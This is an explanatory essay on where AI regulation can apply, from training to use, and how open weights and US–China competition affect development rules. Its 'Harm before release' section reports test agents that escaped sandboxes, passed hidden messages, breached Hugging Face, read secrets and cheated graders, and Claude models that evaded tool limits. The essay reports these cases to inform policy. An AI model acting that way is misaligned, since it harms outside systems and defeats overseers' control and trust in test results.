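# Regulating AI Development When Models Spread Openly and Countries Compete

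## Where rules can apply between a training run and a user

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official orders that governments use to try to limit the harm AI can do while keeping its benefits. Much of the recent debate concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can write text, produce software and do many other tasks. A government can regulate such a model when a company trains it, when the company first releases it, when a business offers it as a service, or when someone uses it.

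Experts disagree about which point between training and use is the best place to apply rules, and two facts make the disagreement hard to settle. Anyone can download many highly capable models and run them without asking the developer. The leading developers are also in rival countries, mainly the United States and China, and one country's rules on training do not bind laboratories in the other. Both facts seem to weaken rules on development. How much they weaken them, and whether rules at later points work any better, depends on what happens to a model between the chips used to train it and the person who uses it.

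### Chips, data and training

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers, often many billions of them, called the model's weights. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and together with a fairly small amount of code they are enough to run it. They are stored as files, so anyone who has a copy can make another.

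Developers train the largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The usual measure of the effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk" (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The EU figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

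A training run of that size is hard to hide because the chip maker knows its customers and the owner of the data centre knows who rents it. A regulator could ask either of them for records, block a sale of chips, or order a cloud company to turn a customer away. Chip manufacture is the clearest chokepoint, a step that few actors control and others cannot easily bypass. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes using it to verify compliance, under international supervision, but warns that governments could use the same controls against legitimate researchers or commercial competitors.

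Training data are harder to monitor because developers and hired workers collect text and images from across the internet, then clean and filter them inside the company. A regulator learns how they did this only if the developer has to document it.

Two cheaper kinds of training, fine-tuning and distillation, can be done without a computing run large enough for a regulator to notice. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and anyone else with the weights can use it to undo those refusals. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" to give it some of the teacher's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000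 examples. The student's developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights, and so can copy some of a model's abilities through its ordinary public service.

### Testing and internal use

Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, and its staff may already be using it for their work. Outside evaluators take part in the testing only if the developer invites them. Bengio and colleagues say that outsiders understand these internally used systems especially poorly. A regulator with inspection powers could read the test results and order more tests, better security or a halt. Without such powers, it would depend on what the company chose to disclose.

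Harm can begin at this step. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a central repository for downloadable models. It acted on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). Someone could also steal a model's weights and remove its safeguards, without being accountable to the developer's customers or lawyers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.

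Such risks arise inside a developer and need different remedies from risks that arise once others have the model, such as fraud or help with a weapon. No rule about publishing weights or about customers' conduct would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Release, hosting, modification and use

When developers release a model, they decide how much of it to share. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and others can use the model only through a service. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Either kind can be a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability any model has reached so far.

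Developers can widen access to a model in stages before publishing its weights. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through a service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote.

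People often call open-weight models "open source", but open-source software comes with what others need to study, change and share it. Most "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full training code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Licences may add restrictions, but these are difficult to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, and Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway.

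A regulator can easily see an open-weight release but can stop it only before the files go online. After that, the repositories that host the weights can check files, show where a model came from and delete it, though their models come from many countries. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* in August 2026 that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. Deletion deters casual users but does little against someone who has already saved a copy.

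Most people never handle a model's weights and instead use a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. The host of a closed model is its developer or a chosen partner, while any firm with enough chips can host an open-weight model. A host can log requests and cut off customers, and a regulator can require it to do both. Ansari describes proposals to make cloud companies check their customers' identities, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These checks suit a few long training jobs better than many small automated requests, and logging what people ask raises greater privacy concerns.

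In local deployment, users run the model on hardware they control, so there is no host, the developer cannot see what they do, and no outside company has logs to hand over. Quantisation makes this easier by storing each weight less precisely, which shrinks the model, usually with some loss of quality. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at 4 bits. The very largest open-weight models still need substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues point out, so well-resourced actors are best able to run or retrain them privately.

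That barrier is lower than it looks, because one skilled group can do the work for everyone else. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. A regulator can see such a version in a public repository, but not if the team keeps it private. At the final step, when people use the model, mostly the consequences are visible, such as a forged video, a hacked company or a patient who received bad advice. Police, courts and industry regulators can punish the person responsible or withdraw a professional licence, usually after the event.

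### Four kinds of rule

The steps suggest a division of rules by the act that triggers them.

| Kind of rule | What triggers it | Who must comply | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development regulation | Training, testing, securing or internally using a model, whether or not anyone releases it | The developer | Report any training run above a compute threshold |
| Release regulation | Publishing weights, or first making a model available to others | The developer | Let an outside body test for dangerous abilities before release |
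| Deployment regulation | Offering a model to others as a product or service | The host or product company | Verify customers' identities and block illegal content |
| Use regulation | Doing something with AI, whichever model it is | The person or organisation using it | Have an employee review every loan that an AI system refuses |

Governments have tried versions of all four. A 2023 US order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. An order of June 2026 instead set up a review of unreleased models. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes this review as voluntary on paper, though within weeks the government had used it to shape the release of two models. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services, which Özcan and colleagues summarise, deal mainly with content, intellectual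 property and users' rights, so they apply largely to deployment.

In practice, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may be a developer, a deployer and a user at once. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU treats anyone who modifies a model as its provider once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The four can also be combined. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert compares AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and bars can lose their licences. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. Buytaert, who founded the open-source project Drupal and favours open weights, would divide AI duties in the same way and block publication only in exceptional cases.

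Under existing rules, outsiders get most of their evidence after the developer has made the choices that are hardest to reverse. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts 33 governance provisions by the stage at which they apply. Of the 11 that apply early, 10 guide a developer's choices, for instance about data or the limits of a model's abilities. All 22 that apply later require evidence such as logs, documents or incident reports. Another researcher might sort some provisions differently, but the difference between the early and later ones is large.

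### A hosted model and a downloaded one

A 2026 episode shows that a government can restrict a model while its developer still controls the weights. In mid-June, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two closed models that Anthropic hosts. The Brennan Center (2026) called the move a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic worked with regulators and added a classifier, a separate program that screens for attempts to exploit software flaws. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company then restored access in stages after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Whatever the merits of the order, it took effect. Within about three weeks, the government had blocked and reopened both models, and Anthropic had changed their safeguards before they returned.

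Microsoft could not fully withdraw WizardLM 2, an open-weight model that its researchers published in 2024. The company took the model down within hours because the team had missed a required test for toxic output, but several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*. OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

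A developer that hosts its model can monitor use and intervene, but it still has to do both well. Customers have overridden the safeguards of hosted models through fine-tuning services that the developers sell. When weights are open, repositories and commercial hosts keep some influence over the people who use their services, but nobody can recall every copy.

### Three positions and four questions

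Supporters of development regulation say governments must regulate training, testing and security because some dangers arise before release and published weights can't be recalled. Supporters of use regulation say capable models will spread whatever one government does, so the law should target harmful conduct and society should strengthen its defences. A third group would regulate the few large AI companies and the supply of advanced chips instead of individual models, because companies and chip factories are much harder to copy than weights.

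Much of the dispute between them comes down to four questions of fact.

A compute threshold works only while dangerous abilities require large training runs. If the compute they require falls quickly, the threshold soon goes out of date. It then misses dangerous models, or a regulator has to lower it until it covers many small developers.

The open–closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year in early 2026. The lag largely determines the adaptation buffer, which is the time hospitals, software companies and others have to prepare between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. Controls on closed models are more valuable when this buffer is long. If it is very short, defenders have little time under any of the three approaches.

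Releasing a model's weights would give up less control than the WizardLM 2 case suggests if developers could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or if most users of open weights kept relying on commercial hosts.

A restriction that only one government adopts may slow its own developers while users download an equivalent model from abroad. It achieves more if rival countries face the same dangers and adopt similar limits, or if they cannot get the chips to replace the models that the first country holds back.

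## The case for regulating development

Supporters of regulating development can accept that capable models will keep spreading from abroad and still want rules on training. Frontier developers are few and easy to find, and a government that wants to control a dangerous model has to act before anyone publishes its weights. Some harm also happens before a model is released, when rules on use don't yet apply to anyone.

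### The argument since 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) gave the argument its standard form in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably stop people misusing a model once it is available, and that its abilities then spread through open release, theft or imitation. They proposed safety standards for frontier developers, a register to show officials who was training which models, and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing. The standards would include a risk assessment before deployment and scrutiny by outsiders.

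In 2023 most of this was a forecast, and some people who shared the worry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought binding rules were premature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he recalls that nobody knew at the time what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved unusually good at hacking. He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which a public authority must approve before they carry passengers.

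His June proposal would require third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their weights and report incidents promptly.

Most of that plan takes effect at release. Three months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that governments and companies must also slow development before release. His first reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason was that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face in July.

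Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models do show it. He estimates that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) before AI reaches critical levels of ability, they could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He would first have outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, then have companies in democracies agree on common limits, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

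Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its own training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have to pace development while society prepared. Some OpenAI researchers went further and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

### Harm before release

The breach is the best evidence that a model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs that began in May. OpenAI runs its agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, inside isolated virtual machines called sandboxes. Many of these had no internet access but could reach an internal service for installing software. Agents meant to work alone began communicating by leaving files there for one another. They also found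 a way to make the service send requests to the internet for them.

An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. The managers who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed.

The test that led to the breach asked agents to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. None of the models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board after re-establishing it. Agents that were stuck went looking for answers on other companies' computers, but the intrusion did not improve their scores. Most already had the correct answer by cheating and wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had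 obtained it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, some of them belonging to its security monitoring tool. The security alert that exposed the agents came on July 19, nearly eight weeks after one first reached the internet.

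The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so only a rule on development could have covered it in advance. Such a rule might not have prevented the breach. Some people at OpenAI knew about the warning signs, but the people who could have acted on them did not. An outside evaluator might have understood the signs, or might have missed them too. A more direct remedy would be to require developers to stop a test and report it whenever an agent gains forbidden internet access.

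Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than these, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and the July breach did little damage. But OpenAI itself calls the breach a "warning shot", and it was not the only company with such a problem.

On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples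 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), they had not told it to stay off the internet and were unsure when it understood that its actions were real. This case is weaker evidence of a model defying its instructions than the OpenAI one, but still evidence that testing can affect outsiders.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the summer's break-ins. But the report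 covers the company's internal use of Claude as well as its evaluations, so the problem also occurs outside tests designed to bring out hacking.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI case independently, but outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents went unnoticed or unreported. Supporters of regulating development see that as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

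The case for guarding against theft rests more on its likely consequences than on confirmed incidents, but Anthropic has acted as though the risk is serious. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. During the delay, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026).

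### What the law now requires

Development rules already exist in the European Union and California, and New York's are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the fullest duties for those with revenue over $500 million a year | Large developers, on similar criteria |
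| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
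| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, not yet in force |

The EU law has the widest reach. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on the systemic-risk duties, unless it can show that the model poses no such risk.

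Providers of open-source models are partly exempt. They can skip the technical documentation and the information for other companies, but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption covers only models with public weights and a free licence, so a licence limited to research does not qualify. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so a frontier developer that publishes its model's weights still has the heaviest duties.

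Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and restrict their availability on the European market or withdraw them. It is disputed whether these powers cover accidents in testing, because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the summer's incidents, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026).

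The same article keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Commission could argue that the agents were in the real world when they were on Hugging Face's servers, but the definition is hard to apply to a break-in that nobody intended. The systemic-risk duties give the Commission a better argument because they expressly cover risks from a model's development. Once a company sells a model in Europe, those duties can cover the company's earlier training and testing of it.

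That argument is weaker for the model mainly responsible for the breach, which OpenAI never planned to sell. It may work for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model that took part, if it was on the European market at the time. The Commission may soon answer the question officially. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

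California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must explain publicly how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also submit summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. But the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify.

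New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline for reports and creates a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator. Congress could still override both laws. Lotz notes that the states have led on AI regulation so far and that federal policymakers are debating whether a federal law should replace state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

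### Proposals to control training itself

None of these three laws expressly allows an official to halt a training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as release. Companies could not go ahead with a model that passed a set level of ability without matching gains in safety.

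The newest element would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next one. This would give people time to examine each generation before it helped build another. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successors without human help but may be able to soon. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it.

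Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. This gap supports his case for a law, since even a company that wants to wait longer is reluctant to do so alone. It also shows how little outsiders can rely on voluntary restraint. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei would let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause in training was warranted, if Congress gave it the power.

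Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to come much closer to that. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

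It would also outlaw systems with any of the listed "precursor" traits, because a ban that applied only once somebody had proved a system superintelligent would probably come too late. This makes the ban much broader. If existing models already have some of these traits, the bill would prohibit products already in use, which is the magazine's complaint. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

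### Foresight, competition and power

Critics doubt that anyone can identify a model's dangers before people use it. Amodei, speaking from experience, concedes much of this. He says a fixed list of safety requirements is likely to direct 95% of a company's compliance effort to things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own policy when that happens, but a legislature takes much longer to change a law.

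Supporters reply that a law can name a few severe dangers and leave the choice of tests to a specialist body. This argument is most convincing for hacking, because testers can measure it and models have now hacked real companies. It is weaker for biological weapons, where Amodei himself says only that the risks may soon follow.

A law requiring more tests of dangerous abilities could also cause more accidents, since several of the 2026 break-ins happened during such tests, with safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI also found agents reasoning about how the grading program worked, so a test may not show how a model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested. Rules on testing would therefore have to cover the security of the test as well as the score.

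Critics also complain that compliance favours large firms. The investor David Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares safety rules to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could ever reach the market. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, including itself, and that whether a regulation helps incumbents depends on its contents.

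The thresholds protect start-ups for now. A new company with a small model has no duties under SB 53, although falling training costs will bring more firms over a fixed threshold. The complaint is stronger for open-weight developers of any size. A company that keeps its weights private can pass a safety test by adding filters and monitoring its customers, but an open-weight developer cannot rely on either. The same standard could therefore permit a closed model and forbid an equally capable open one. This could be unfair or could reflect a higher risk, depending on how well safeguards hold up after the weights are published.

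A licensing system would also give somebody the power to decide who may build AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and suggest another way to organise safety talks. Both articles object mainly to companies setting the pace, and a public regulator would partly meet that objection.

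Licensing would not resolve the worry about government power. The US government's June order against two Anthropic models showed how quickly officials can cut off access to a model, and a licensing body would hold a similar power permanently. Amodei would limit that power to the four dangers he identifies, add protections against political favouritism and let licensed private bodies do the testing. Those limits would help only if courts enforced them against a government that might treat AI as a matter of national security.

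### If every rival publishes its weights

If one country adopted all of these rules while every developer elsewhere published its weights, the rules would do little about fraud, hacking or weapons development by people who could download an equivalent model. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the hacking ability of the models in the breach. Protection against theft would also lose much of its value, since it would matter only for abilities that open models had not yet matched.

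Open models and competition between countries would do little to weaken the case for regulating accidents inside a laboratory. When a company's agents escape from a test, they can harm anyone they reach, whether or not a foreign developer has published a similar model. A government that required secure test environments and prompt reports would reduce this danger from every laboratory it regulated, even if no other country did the same. It could not prevent the same accident in a foreign laboratory.

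Dangerous internal use falls into the same category. A rule could stop a company from letting an unreleased model run its research unsupervised, which would reduce the chance of that company losing control. But a waiting period slows the regulated company while its rivals continue, and if they pass it, the most dangerous internal use will happen where the rule does not apply. Secure testing sets a company back far less than a long pause does, so a country acting alone can require it with much less fear of falling behind.

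Reporting duties would also remain useful. A frontier company is usually the first to see a new ability, and if it warned defenders early, they could use more of the adaptation buffer.

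## The case for regulating use and strengthening defences

Supporters of use regulation start from the worst case for development rules, where anyone can download a capable model and no single government can prevent it. They want the law to target harmful conduct and governments to make hospitals, banks and power companies harder to attack. Neither policy depends on who trained the model or where.

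### Why context matters

A model that writes persuasive emails can help a charity raise money or a thief steal passwords. The weights are the same in both cases, and the request may be too. The difference is who sends the email and why, which the developer usually can't see. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or a calculator. Neither can ensure that nobody uses the product to do harm. Howard argues that if the law made them liable anyway, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build general-purpose tools.

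Tests before release have a similar limitation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that a regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool and every setting, including tools invented after the model passed. It recommends evaluating systems continuously in real use, and compares this to how governments regulate driving and medical practice.

Existing law covers a good deal of harmful conduct. Fraud, for example, is a crime whichever AI model is used to commit it. In November 2026 a Florida man received 47 months in prison for a fraud in which he impersonated a popular streamer, partly by using AI to mimic the streamer's voice. Investors lost about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, according to the Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026).

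Laws against discrimination and negligence also apply when people use AI. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program sorted the applications, and a doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice can still be negligent. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Congress passed it long before hospitals used much AI, but it governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

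These rules also apply when the model is foreign. A bank in Ohio that uses a Chinese open-weight model to refuse loans has to obey the same lending laws as a bank that uses Claude. An American court can enforce those laws against the bank even if it has no power over the model's developer.

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, compares AI models to hammers in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't restrict how hammers are made. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because governments do regulate how companies make explosives and medicines, and much of the dispute is about whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or more like those products. The firm also argues that rules on how engineers build a model do not change whether a criminal is liable for using it to commit fraud,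 a point that doesn't depend on the analogy.

American state legislators mostly seem to have taken this approach. The International Center for Law and Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* reviewed state AI bills and found that most do not regulate how AI systems are built.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this outlook in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they reject the idea that AI is akin to a separate species that may become superintelligent. They expect AI's economic effects to arrive slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability changes much.

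However, slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Attackers don't have to reorganise a company before they can use a new ability. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

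They contrast nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous ability out of most people's hands, with resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on one chokepoint, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. To keep it working, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and then decide which models anyone could release. They ask supporters of strong controls to say how far they would go.

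Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such controls, but they want stronger justification for a measure if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time, so they share some ground with supporters of development rules.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. Fuzzers are freely downloadable programs that feed unusual inputs to software until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders have gained a great deal from fuzzers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The precedent is also imperfect for current AI, because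 a fuzzer only finds a flaw and a person has to carry out the rest of the attack, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out the attack themselves.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan place this view on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. They think many AI executives take AI's power seriously but neglect the obstacles, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of existing institutions tend to neglect AI's power instead. The three researchers take both seriously. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

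They are also less sure than Amodei that AI will soon improve itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written. If agents can't do open-ended research, a waiting period between generations of models is less urgent. The test results could go out of date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

### Stout and the companies that sell access

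Stout (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through economics in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Economists who study law use the term "least-cost avoider" for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Stout thinks this is often the company that sells access to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The company can see how customers open accounts, how they pay and patterns in their requests. Rules on such companies regulate deployment, so Stout's position goes beyond defending rules on use.

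His main example is a dispute from July 2026. The White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of building its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Stout replies that a ban on open weights would not address the alleged misconduct, which was fraudulent access to an American company's service and the use of restricted chips. A ban could even make security worse by protecting American companies from competitors who had exploited their weak defences, which would give those companies less reason to improve.

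Stout also doubts that a ban would work legally. Adding Moonshot to the US export blacklist would restrict what American firms could sell it, but Americans could still download its models. Freely published software generally falls outside export rules. A president might instead use the emergency-powers law, but it exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects rules on services and transactions to have a better chance in court.

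He sees open models as part of the defence. Billions of devices need protection, and a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model cannot provide it. A free model running locally could check messages for phishing or read security logs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the security tools from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source partly for this reason.

The evidence that API owners can stop misuse is mixed. Stout himself cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories got their data even though Anthropic had a strong motive to stop them and could see the traffic. API owners also can't monitor a model that someone runs at home. Like supporters of development regulation, Stout wants laboratories to secure their own tests, but unlike them, he expects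 companies to do this faster than legislators could.

### Which step each defence blocks

Most serious harms require several steps, so a defender can often prevent them by blocking one. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators look at the whole chain of events in a use of AI, rather than the AI system alone, and reinforce whatever already limits the harm.

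**Patching** a flaw in a program stops code written to exploit that flaw, whether a person or a model wrote the code. But the software's maker first has to learn of the flaw, and then every owner has to install the patch. Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, help makers learn of them. Kapoor and Narayanan want bounties to cover more than technology companies' products, and they want schools, hospitals and power grids to get AI-assisted security testing that these institutions cannot now carry out themselves. Speeding up installation is harder. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it are more exposed than they were before its release.

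**DNA synthesis screening** is meant to stop people from turning a dangerous design on a computer into a physical pathogen. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens compares each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and refuses suspicious orders. A refused customer would lack the material even with excellent instructions from a chatbot. Screening fails if the buyer finds a supplier that does not screen, or if the dangerous sequence is unlike any in the database. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose it alongside other measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. They add that an attacker also needs specialised equipment and practical skill.

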